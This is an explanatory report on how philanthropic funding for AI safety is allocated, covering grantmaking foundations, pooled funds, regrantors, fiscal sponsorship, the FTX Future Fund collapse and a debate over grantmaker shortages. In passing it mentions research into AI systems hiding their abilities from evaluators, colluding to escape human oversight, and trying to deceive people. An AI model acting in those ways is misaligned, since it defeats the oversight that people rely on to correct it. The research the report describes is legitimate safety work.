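# How philanthropic funding for AI safety is allocated

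## How money travels from a donor to AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones. Technical researchers test how models behave, study their internal workings and develop ways to keep them under human control. Governance and policy specialists work on laws, standards and international agreements. Others build the field through courses, fellowships, shared offices and grants for career changes. Funders differ on what else the field includes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders, notes that the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic includes the welfare of AI systems, while the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, includes defences against biological threats. As of 1 November 2026, the thirteen funders in Manifund's main table expected to give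 about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Some money is counted twice, however, and the largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, also covers other catastrophic risks.

Much of this work has no paying customer. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, argues that a company advancing AI is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. Competition then pushes each company to spend too little on safety. Governments have a related problem, since even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit of the research it funds. Coefficient advises donors, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its argument implies only that companies and governments will spend too little, not that they will spend nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, for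 example, all back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that philanthropists also support. Gifts probably matter most where company funding would create a conflict of interest, as with research that might embarrass the company or campaigns for rules that would bind it. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

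### Four routes for $100,000

The funder is the person or foundation that provides the money. Most large funders let someone else choose the grants. A grantmaker is an employee who finds and investigates possible grants, then recommends or approves them. An evaluator, who usually works part-time, scores applications in a shared funding round. A regrantor has a budget of someone else's money to give away at their own discretion. Some people hold several of these roles.

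Imagine a researcher who needs $100,000 for a year of salary and computing time.

At a staffed foundation, that $100,000 is a small fraction of a donor's fortune. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money, and Coefficient's grantmakers recommend where it should go. According to Manifund, Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, so the researcher may never have applied. A grantmaker looks into the work and makes the case for it to colleagues. The grantmaker can drop the idea, a superior can turn it down, and Good Ventures, as a separate organisation, can in principle decline to pay. The researcher's university can also refuse the money.

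Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, which both advise wealthy donors, are hard for small donors to work with. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview expects clients of its advisory service to give at least $1 million a year. Individual researchers might not deal with Coefficient either. In September 2026 it transferred its career-development grants, along with money to support them, to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. People changing careers now apply to BlueDot, whose staff decide on the applications.

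A pooled fund suits a donor whose whole gift is $100,000. Many donors pay into it, the charity that houses it holds the money, and one team chooses the grants. Donors have no say over which researchers receive grants or how much they get. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report describes how one such fund works. Its managers took applications for about a month, received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and reopened applications for another two weeks. They then chose 21 grants worth $875,150 through independent voting and discussion. The large donation increased the money available and gave more people a chance to apply, but the managers still chose the recipients.

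A fund's managers can refuse an application, and the host charity may also be reluctant to approve it. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund looks similar to applicants, but it describes itself as a "virtual fund" that organises applications and evaluation to help donors decide where to give. In the last quarter of 2019, six evaluators, called Recommenders, advised the fund itself and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (*SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2019). A procedure called the S-Process turned their judgments into suggested grant amounts, but the funders made the final decision.

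When a donor gives through a regrantor, one person chooses the grants instead of a committee. On the Manifund platform, a donor can put $100,000 into a chosen regrantor's budget. Manifund holds the money and pays the researcher the regrantor picks. No one else has to agree that the research is worth funding, though Manifund can still stop the payment. The main attraction is speed. The Falcon Fund, which regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads on Manifund, aims to decide within about a week on grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000. The Transformative AI Fund, the pooled fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, quotes six to eight weeks and warns applicants that it may take longer.

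A donor who already knows the researcher can give without relying on outside judges. But a US donor can generally deduct a gift from taxable income only if it goes to a registered charity, and an individual researcher is not one. The donor can instead give through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status. The donor chooses the project, and the sponsor holds the money and pays the wages and bills. The sponsor can refuse to take the project on.

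Grants often combine routes. A 2025 entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, lists Tallinn as the source of $79,000 for a project called Algorithm Design and Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity. This grant combined a recommendation from the fund's 2025 round with payment to a sponsor. It also illustrates the difference between restricted and unrestricted grants, which causes some confusion. A restricted grant pays only for a stated purpose, while an unrestricted grant, which funders often label "general support", leaves the spending to the recipient. Tallinn's grant was for general support of Algorithm Design, so the project's leaders could decide how to use it, but a sponsor that receives money on those terms should not spend it on another of its projects.

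Money can pass through a donor-advised fund before taking any of these routes. The donor gives to a charity that runs such accounts, normally takes the tax deduction straight away, and later advises the charity where to send the money. The charity legally owns the money and can reject the advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If our imagined $100,000 goes from a donor-advised fund to a fiscal sponsor, either charity can refuse to pass it on to the researcher.

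### Recommended, committed and disbursed

A grant on a public list may be at any of three stages: recommended by an adviser, committed (promised by the funder), or disbursed (paid out).

A fund can reduce its recommendations after announcing them. On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $64.58 million in recommendations from its main round, but by 15 October the total had fallen to $63.13 million. In between, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found objectionable. He had already received a faster grant, and the fund said that the funders would not pay the remainder.

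Donors can commit far more than they have paid out. According to Manifund, the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy* reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved grant agreements for more than $750 million, and disbursed nearly $200 million. Estimates of how much the foundation had given could therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they counted commitments or payments. Multi-year grants also complicate annual totals. Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, from 2025, covers three years, so a count of commitments puts all of it in 2025, while a count of payments may spread it over several years.

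Recipients may be unable to do the work if promised money doesn't arrive, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund discovered in 2022.

### From 2015 to the FTX Future Fund

Coefficient Giving says it began supporting AI safety in 2015. It was then a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it became independent, as Open Philanthropy, in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The Long-Term Future Fund also started in 2017, as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019, with about $2 million of Tallinn's money that came through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

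The Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Using archived copies of the fund's website, Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, put its spending at $132 million across 262 grants and investments by June, part of it through regrantors. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety, one of several subjects it supported. The article also cites a count by *The New York Times* of more than $530 million that FTX and its associates gave or promised to AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in the AI developer Anthropic.

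FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day according to Howcroft, or the day before according to Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites a single unnamed source who said that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid out, a large sum compared with everything the fund had announced by June.

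Howcroft describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had approved but not yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't find any and left the day after the deadline.

Grantees who had already received money from FTX worried that they would have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate may be able to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which lawyers call a clawback. FTX's estate also looked into earlier payments. It asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, about $6.5 million that FTX had paid between May and September 2022, as crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reported. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity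 that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced in *EV updates* that its British and American arms had paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX in 2022.

Some recipients felt obliged to give up FTX money whether or not the law required it. The Alignment Research Center said, in a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, that its $1.25 million morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return the money. BERI returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Individuals are less able to do this because they have usually lived on the grant. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is by a grantee who had spent most of $33,000 on the agreed work and concluded that the remaining $6,000 should go to the victims or to charity.

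By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Its lawyers decided the smallest donations were not worth the cost of pursuing, according to the court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency newsletter, counted more than thirty lawsuits that the estate filed within a few days in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims fell. Several were against political committees and nonprofits. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* says most remaining grantees should be safe, although a commenter in New Zealand pointed out that other countries' laws might allow more time.

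Two organisations outside AI safety had turned the fund down before the collapse. The data publisher Our World in Data declined $7.5 million, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither told Bloomberg News why, so it is hard to say whether they had spotted a problem. Ridge Barker, a lawyer who spoke to the same reporters, thought it unreasonable to expect charities to catch what well-resourced investors had missed. Effective Ventures had let many projects start quickly under a shared legal structure. After the settlement, it began turning them into independent organisations because the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of centralisation.

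### New channels since 2023

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join. Outside donors had by then given more than $300 million on its recommendation, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health. Coefficient Giving had yet to carry out most of its plan to open AI safety funding to new donors.

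Funding expanded in 2026. BlueDot had given away about $12,000 before that year and more than $9 million by 1 November. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Oliver Habryka, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2019 round, announced Lightcone Commons, a new shared round with part-time evaluators. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round.

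Several of these channels share funders. Moskovitz, who already funded the field through Good Ventures, provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn provided the other $34.10 million. Both men also backed the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher whom one panel turns down can now apply to another, but the money may come from the same two people.

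## Staff-led grantmaking and donor advice

Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams. Much of the field's money depends on how they find grants and get them approved. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. Some teams skip parts of this process, and Coefficient made all of it faster in 2026.

### From first conversation to renewal

Suppose a small American nonprofit wants $1 million to spend two years testing whether AI models hide their abilities from evaluators. A Coefficient employee, called the grant investigator, probably makes the first approach. After talking to the nonprofit about its work, the investigator writes a short note to a manager or another senior colleague, saying why the grant might be worth making and what still needs checking. This saves both sides time, because senior staff can refuse before the nonprofit has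 drawn up detailed plans. Investigators often skip the note if the nonprofit has already answered a public call for applications or is having a grant renewed at about the same size. Certain senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which they can recommend without the standard approval.

The investigation normally takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the nonprofit would do, why it would matter, what difficulties it expects, and how it would use grants of different sizes. Investigators often have close ties to the people they assess, so Coefficient Giving makes each of them keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict.

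If the investigator still favours the grant, they expand the note into a fuller case, which managers and senior leaders discuss, usually for a week or two. The approvers sometimes want changes, such as a narrower project or funding for an extra employee, and the investigator then goes back to the nonprofit before seeking approval again.

Approval at this point is only conditional, because the company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to another body, such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or an affiliate called Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., which carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. In practice, the staff's decision nearly always stands. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have eventually received funding, and in most of the remaining cases the grantee had asked to cancel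 or postpone.

In 2024, the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 days for American universities, and 76 days for foreign universities. Our nonprofit could therefore expect payment roughly two to four months after the investigation began.

The investigator then gets in touch about every six months, by phone or with a form. Coefficient asks for written reports only when it or its funding partners are legally required to collect them, as is common with grants to individuals, for-profit companies and foreign organisations. Shortly before the grant ends, Coefficient investigates again, looking at what the nonprofit achieved and whether it should get more funding. A refusal at this stage could leave the nonprofit unable to pay salaries. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, when the farm animal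 team decides not to renew a grant, it often softens this by funding the grantee for one more year at the same annual level, though it doesn't promise to. The AI teams may have different practices.

### Faster and larger grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving had loosened this procedure by September 2026. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff had also shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar a funder will accept).

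The post gives two reasons for hurrying. AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years, and much of the work to prepare for it hasn't started. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors, and thinks groups that grow now will be able to use those donors' money well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient thinks money they receive today is worth more than the same money in two years.

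In an example of its new speed, Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. The money is an initial grant towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit that looks for more rigorous ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that the organisation had existed only since June. Resolution lists among its founders Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and members of that institute's alignment team and of the research group Timaeus. Coefficient was probably able to move quickly because it could judge the founders by their earlier work.

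Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient's description of its process gives four to six months for complex commitments. Of the grant, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. This split lets Coefficient promise enough for a new organisation to recruit ambitiously, while holding back part of the money if the researchers don't come. Resolution has no other funder at first, so it is very exposed to a change of mind at Coefficient. It hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

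It's too early to know whether fewer approvals have led to worse grants, since the biggest ones are only months old. A second or third approver would presumably catch some mistakes, but would also take up staff time, which Coefficient says is the main thing stopping it from doing more.

Some of these grants are also hard for outsiders to track. Manifund couldn't find the grants to Resolution or Tsimerman in Coefficient's public database. Coefficient has long left some grants out, and Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives reasons such as the safety of grantees abroad, their privacy, and the risk of helping political opponents. Such reasons don't seem to apply to grants that Coefficient has itself announced, so the database may be out of date.

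### Open calls, renewals and active grantmaking

Grantmakers can wait for applications, renew funding for groups they already support, or try to get a new project started. These approaches take very different amounts of work.

A request for proposals, or RFP, is a public call for applications on stated subjects. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and starred those staff most wanted to fund. One starred area was control evaluations, which test whether AI systems that have gone wrong could work together to escape human oversight. A dagger marked areas where applicants faced a higher bar, including entirely new approaches to controlling systems far more capable than people. Coefficient acknowledged that the list leaned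 towards subjects its evaluators already knew. The list helped applicants whose ideas fitted it by showing them what staff wanted before they wrote anything, but it probably discouraged people with unfamiliar ideas.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Coefficient expected to answer within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send a full proposal and aimed to decide about two months later. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research organisation. Applications closed as planned on 15 April 2025.

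A separate Coefficient Giving *Request for Proposals* covered AI governance. At the first stage, staff mainly considered whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, what the applicant had done before, and how good their judgment seemed. Staff looked more closely at costs and possible harms at later stages. A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and a larger one could follow if the work succeeded. A $100,000 grant to the researcher in the previous section would have fallen below this range, and Coefficient preferred to leave projects of that size to other funders.

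Coefficient had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field and less time reading applications. It was pleased with the applications it had funded and still expected its governance giving to grow.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, depends more on open calls, since it doesn't otherwise accept unsolicited proposals. According to Manifund, the foundation selected 27 projects for a $10 million AI safety programme in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. It ran three more calls in 2026 and planned to decide on two of them that summer, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from any of the three. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and the Schmidt site still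 listed no successor. Manifund doesn't claim that his departure caused the delay, but losing one person would certainly affect a foundation with perhaps two people working on AI safety.

When a grant is up for renewal, the investigator can look at what the grantee did with the last one, and much of the groundwork is already done. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, received a three-year, $68 million renewal. Coefficient Giving says this is more than double its support over the previous four years, so the annual rate rose from less than $8.5 million to almost $23 million. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity. Two of Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an existing grantee that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people.

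In both cases, Coefficient's grantmakers had encouraged the grantee to come back with bigger plans. This is useful if a good organisation has kept its budget small out of habit, or because it assumed that no one would pay for more. But an investigator who has urged a group to expand may find it harder to notice that the expansion plan is weak, and on a typical grant only one other person now has to agree.

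Active grantmaking means identifying a gap and recruiting people to fill it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, explains the method in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). Staff work out what kind of organisation is missing, look for a suitable founder, and try to persuade that person to take the money, adjusting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include software that detects attempts to steal an AI model, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Some people were already working on these problems, but not at the scale he wanted, and funders weren't receiving good applications to do more.

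This takes much longer than reading an application. A grantmaker may spend weeks on a gap before finding out that the best candidate doesn't want to leave their job. Muehlhauser was hiring recruiters to help with the search, and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a recruiter who was hired.

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026 to do this on a larger scale. Anyone can apply, as with an RFP, but Coefficient also approaches possible founders directly, runs a talent scout programme and pays a bounty for successful referrals, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it would like to fund, and founders can also propose their own.

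Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of funding, named with terms from startup investing. Pre-seed funding of $200,000 to $2 million gives people 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team, and they don't need to have set up an organisation. Seed funding of $2 million to $20 million covers 18 to 36 months of launching and growing an organisation, and requires a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. Scale funding starts at $20 million and can exceed $200 million, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record. A team that is doing well after three months can apply for the next size straight away.

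Promising candidates send a proposal and then pitch to Coefficient's staff in a short meeting, though especially strong ones may go directly to the meeting. Coefficient limits the workload by automatically filtering out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-generated. It doesn't promise everyone a reply, so an applicant rejected by mistake at this stage may never find out.

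### Advising other donors

An adviser does much of the same work as a grantmaker, but the donor makes the final choice. For a client who wants to give $5 million, an adviser might ask what the client cares about, investigate several organisations and recommend three. The client might then fund two and reject the third as too political. Good Ventures hardly ever rejects Coefficient's recommendations.

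Manifund describes Longview Philanthropy as primarily an adviser. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. It designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and directs most of the money through recommendations to them, though it also runs its own funds. It has no permanent application form. Its staff look for organisations themselves and occasionally issue a request for proposals.

Coefficient Giving is building a similar business. Its *Custom grant portfolios* offers clients recommendations every month, quarter or year. Clients can pay the grantees themselves or have Coefficient handle the contracts, payments and reports. On 30 October 2026, Coefficient announced that Joe Huston would run its advisory work and oversee its expansion.

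Advice lets several donors share one investigation. In its governance RFP, Coefficient told applicants that Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists might fund them, and asked permission to pass on their materials. But if Coefficient's investigator is unimpressed, the other donors may never hear about the project. Clients don't necessarily see Coefficient's favourite projects either, because it recommends grants where it thinks the client's money would make the most difference, and Good Ventures may already be funding the favourites in full.

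Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit whose work includes AI welfare, is closer to a staffed foundation. It planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its subjects, in grants of $100,000 to $15 million. It finds most grants through its own research and doesn't answer most proposals. It isn't looking for donations, but says it may be able to advise people who want to give more than $1 million to the same subjects.

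### Is AI safety short of grantmakers?

Views in the field about what limits grantmaking have changed. In 2023 *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* reported, mostly from word of mouth, that money had become scarce after several years in which grantmakers had more money than good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient when it was still Open Philanthropy, thought a shortage of grantmakers had limited his team. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

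Muehlhauser made the case for a shortage of staff on 13 May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The post was a job advertisement, so he had a reason to make the need sound urgent. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two, and society has built very little of what it needs to cope.
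2. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, as gifts or as investments with a social purpose.
3. Only a tiny number of people can vet projects for these donors or recruit founders for new ones, so most of the money is waiting.
4. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million.
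5. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have moved usually stays in an account for another year.

He concluded that Coefficient's next hires would be among the people with the most influence per head in AI safety.

The $30 million estimate is believable as an average. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to this area in 2026, or about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI-focused teams. The contribution of one more person is harder to estimate, because existing staff presumably choose the best grants first and leave weaker ones for the newcomer. The conclusion also depends heavily on the claim that the money would otherwise go unspent. If another adviser would have placed the same $30 million two months later, the new grantmaker has only sped up the funding by two months, which has some value but much less than $30 million.

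Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied on 17 May that he couldn't see why money should be waiting. He named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards. The first three study dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI systems, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. He hadn't researched the list and offered it only to show that such organisations exist. But if he was roughly right, one person could allocate $50 million without searching for recipients.

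Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had sometimes hired him as an evaluator. The fund hires people who know the field, gives them a month or two, and allocates millions of dollars on their advice. These evaluators mostly rely on common sense about which organisations seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, grantmaking is fairly easy and Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

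Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a gap in its budget for several reasons. Some groups want a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from Coefficient. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has found other funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Other groups could do some good with another $10 million, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's funding standard. A group may also have only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient may not know because it can't recheck every grantee every few months. Some groups were waiting for an investigation that nobody had time to start. Alexander's information might also be out of date, since a group that was short of money last month could have had a large grant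 approved since. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser said he didn't know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees. He guessed that the same explanations covered many of the grantees Coefficient had funded before. In a few cases he knew something that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. He also thought the comparison missed most of what he was hiring for. As far as he knew, nearly all of the fund's grants went to applicants, while his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking.

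This last reply is the strongest, because it allows both men to be right about their own kind of grant. Part-time evaluators may be able to choose between established organisations but have no time to find a founder for a new one. But the reply narrows the original claim a lot, from a shortage of people who can give money away to a shortage of people who can start new organisations.

Muehlhauser's other explanations only partly support him, because only the queue and the lack of time to recheck grantees are problems that more staff would solve. Hiring won't help a group that wants money from someone other than Coefficient, or one that falls below the bar. He didn't say how many groups were in each position, so readers can't tell how much of the $50 million was delayed by a shortage of grantmakers. He also didn't explain why Coefficient couldn't give trusted grantees more money with less checking.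 By September it was doing something close to that, with shorter investigations, fewer approvals and much larger renewals. Some of the delay in May therefore came from its own procedure, although Coefficient still named staff time as its main limit after the changes.

Alexander showed only that the five organisations could do some good with the money. He gave no reason to think they would do more with it than anyone else would, which is what Coefficient has to consider. He also offered no evidence that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick decisions turn out well. Some may turn out well because Coefficient had already spent months investigating the same organisations. In that case, the evaluators are relying on the slow work that he thinks may be unnecessary.

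Alexander and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whom Coefficient needs. A colleague of Muehlhauser's had said that people with about six years of experience were the scarcest, and Alexander complained that the advertisement should have made this clear. Muehlhauser replied that generalist jobs often suit recent graduates, and that several he had hired moved a great deal of money in their first 18 months. But he could take on only so many before he needed experienced managers to supervise them. Coefficient also trains newcomers through a fellowship with MATS. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists possible tasks for fellows, including helping to lead investigations, interviewing experts about gaps and drafting parts of future RFPs. By 15 October 2026, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. It had just finished a hiring round for its AI programmes, so it may just have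 been busy training the people it had found.

Moskovitz's decision to give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 is consistent with either view. He may trust its part-time evaluators, or Coefficient's staff may have been unable to place all the money he wanted to give. One commenter on the May post suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of Muehlhauser's explanations applied to each applicant, so that evaluators would know whether a group was below Coefficient's funding bar or still in its queue.

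## Pooled funds and fiscal sponsorship

People confuse pooled funds with fiscal sponsors because both hold other people's donations and can refuse to pay, but they usually refuse for different reasons. A pooled fund often turns down a good project because it has better ones to fund. A fiscal sponsor doesn't normally rank its projects against each other. It turns down a project that isn't charitable, might get the sponsor sued, or would be too much trouble to run.

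Manifund combines features of pooled funds and fiscal sponsorship. Researchers post proposals on its site and donors choose which projects to fund, while Manifund handles the money much as a fiscal sponsor would. In the Falcon Fund, donors let Marcus Abramovitch choose the projects, which makes it a small pooled fund. Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which it reports had divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications by July 2026. All of that money came from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, so it was not pooled. It therefore makes more sense to classify each payment than to classify Manifund as a whole.

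A pooled fund can also have a fiscal sponsor. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, which was a sponsored project of Effective Ventures. The fund's managers picked the grants, but a gift to the fund was legally a gift to Effective Ventures.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund voted

Anyone could give to the Long-Term Future Fund. About 40% of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and in 2023 the fund was trying to become less dependent on it. Open Philanthropy temporarily gave $2 for every $1 from other donors. All of this money went to grantees, because the fund raised money for its running costs separately.

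The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how the fund voted on grants in August 2023. One manager, the principal investigator, investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, then 2.9. If the investigator gave our researcher's $100,000 application 3.5 and a colleague gave it 2.5, the average of 3.0 would be enough. If a third manager then scored it 2.0, the average would fall to about 2.7 and the fund would reject the application.

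Most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund never received three scores. Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund since February 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that by default only one manager looked at an application, and then she checked it too. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. In 2020 they funded 34 of 211 applications. Between March 2022 and March 2023 they received 878 and funded 263, worth about $9.1 million. Half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, some much longer. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

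A former manager, replying to Bergal, thought the lack of time also affected who got money. Managers with a few hours a week relied on people they knew, so they readily funded applicants from their own social circles and probably missed good ones from outside. They also found it easier to fund an individual than to assess a new organisation with a large budget. This is one insider's impression, though it fits Bergal's account of the managers' workload.

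The fund's threshold for approving grants depended on donations. To keep it at 2.5, where it had been until July 2023, the managers would have needed roughly $5 million for the next six months, and they had about $1 million in reserves and promised donations. They published invented but representative grants to show donors what more money would fund. With $1 million, they might pay a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning $120,000 for a year's work on understanding language models. With $5 million, they could also pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $10 million, they might also send a student to present a paper that the managers didn't consider especially important. A new donation pays for grants near the threshold, so it is unlikely to fund the best project on the fund's list.

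Donors learned less about these choices as the fund grew. Bergal stopped requiring the detailed written reports that the fund had published in earlier years, and she let some grantees stay off the public list. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended was for grants it didn't report publicly. She thought the reduced transparency was justified because it let the fund make more grants and support people who needed privacy.

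### Why the fund closed

The fund gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, and then $1.2 million in 2025. The drop appears to be real. Although the fund's public database is missing about 123 grants from its whole history, Manifund found that the database and a separate EA Funds chart agree exactly for 2025, on 20 grants worth $1,156,340. The fund was barely viable that year by the standard set in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a defence of the fund written for donors. It had argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, since $1 million pays for only about ten people for a year.

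A shortage of donations can't be the whole explanation. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, more than three times what it had granted in all of 2025. Some money had reached it late, but this was only about a tenth of the final balance. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, which splits its donations between other funds, recorded three payments in dollars to Longview between July and December 2025, totalling $376,775. The managers probably lacked the time to grant all the money they had.

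Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few other funders existed when the fund started in 2017, but several now handle large numbers of similar applications. The managers also thought their other work would do more good, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

Friction with the fund's host, which the managers had also blamed, affected which grants Parikh was willing to consider. Many of the grants that excited him most also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism and took up a disproportionate amount of time. He increasingly chose grants with the host's limits in mind. He thought the host's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

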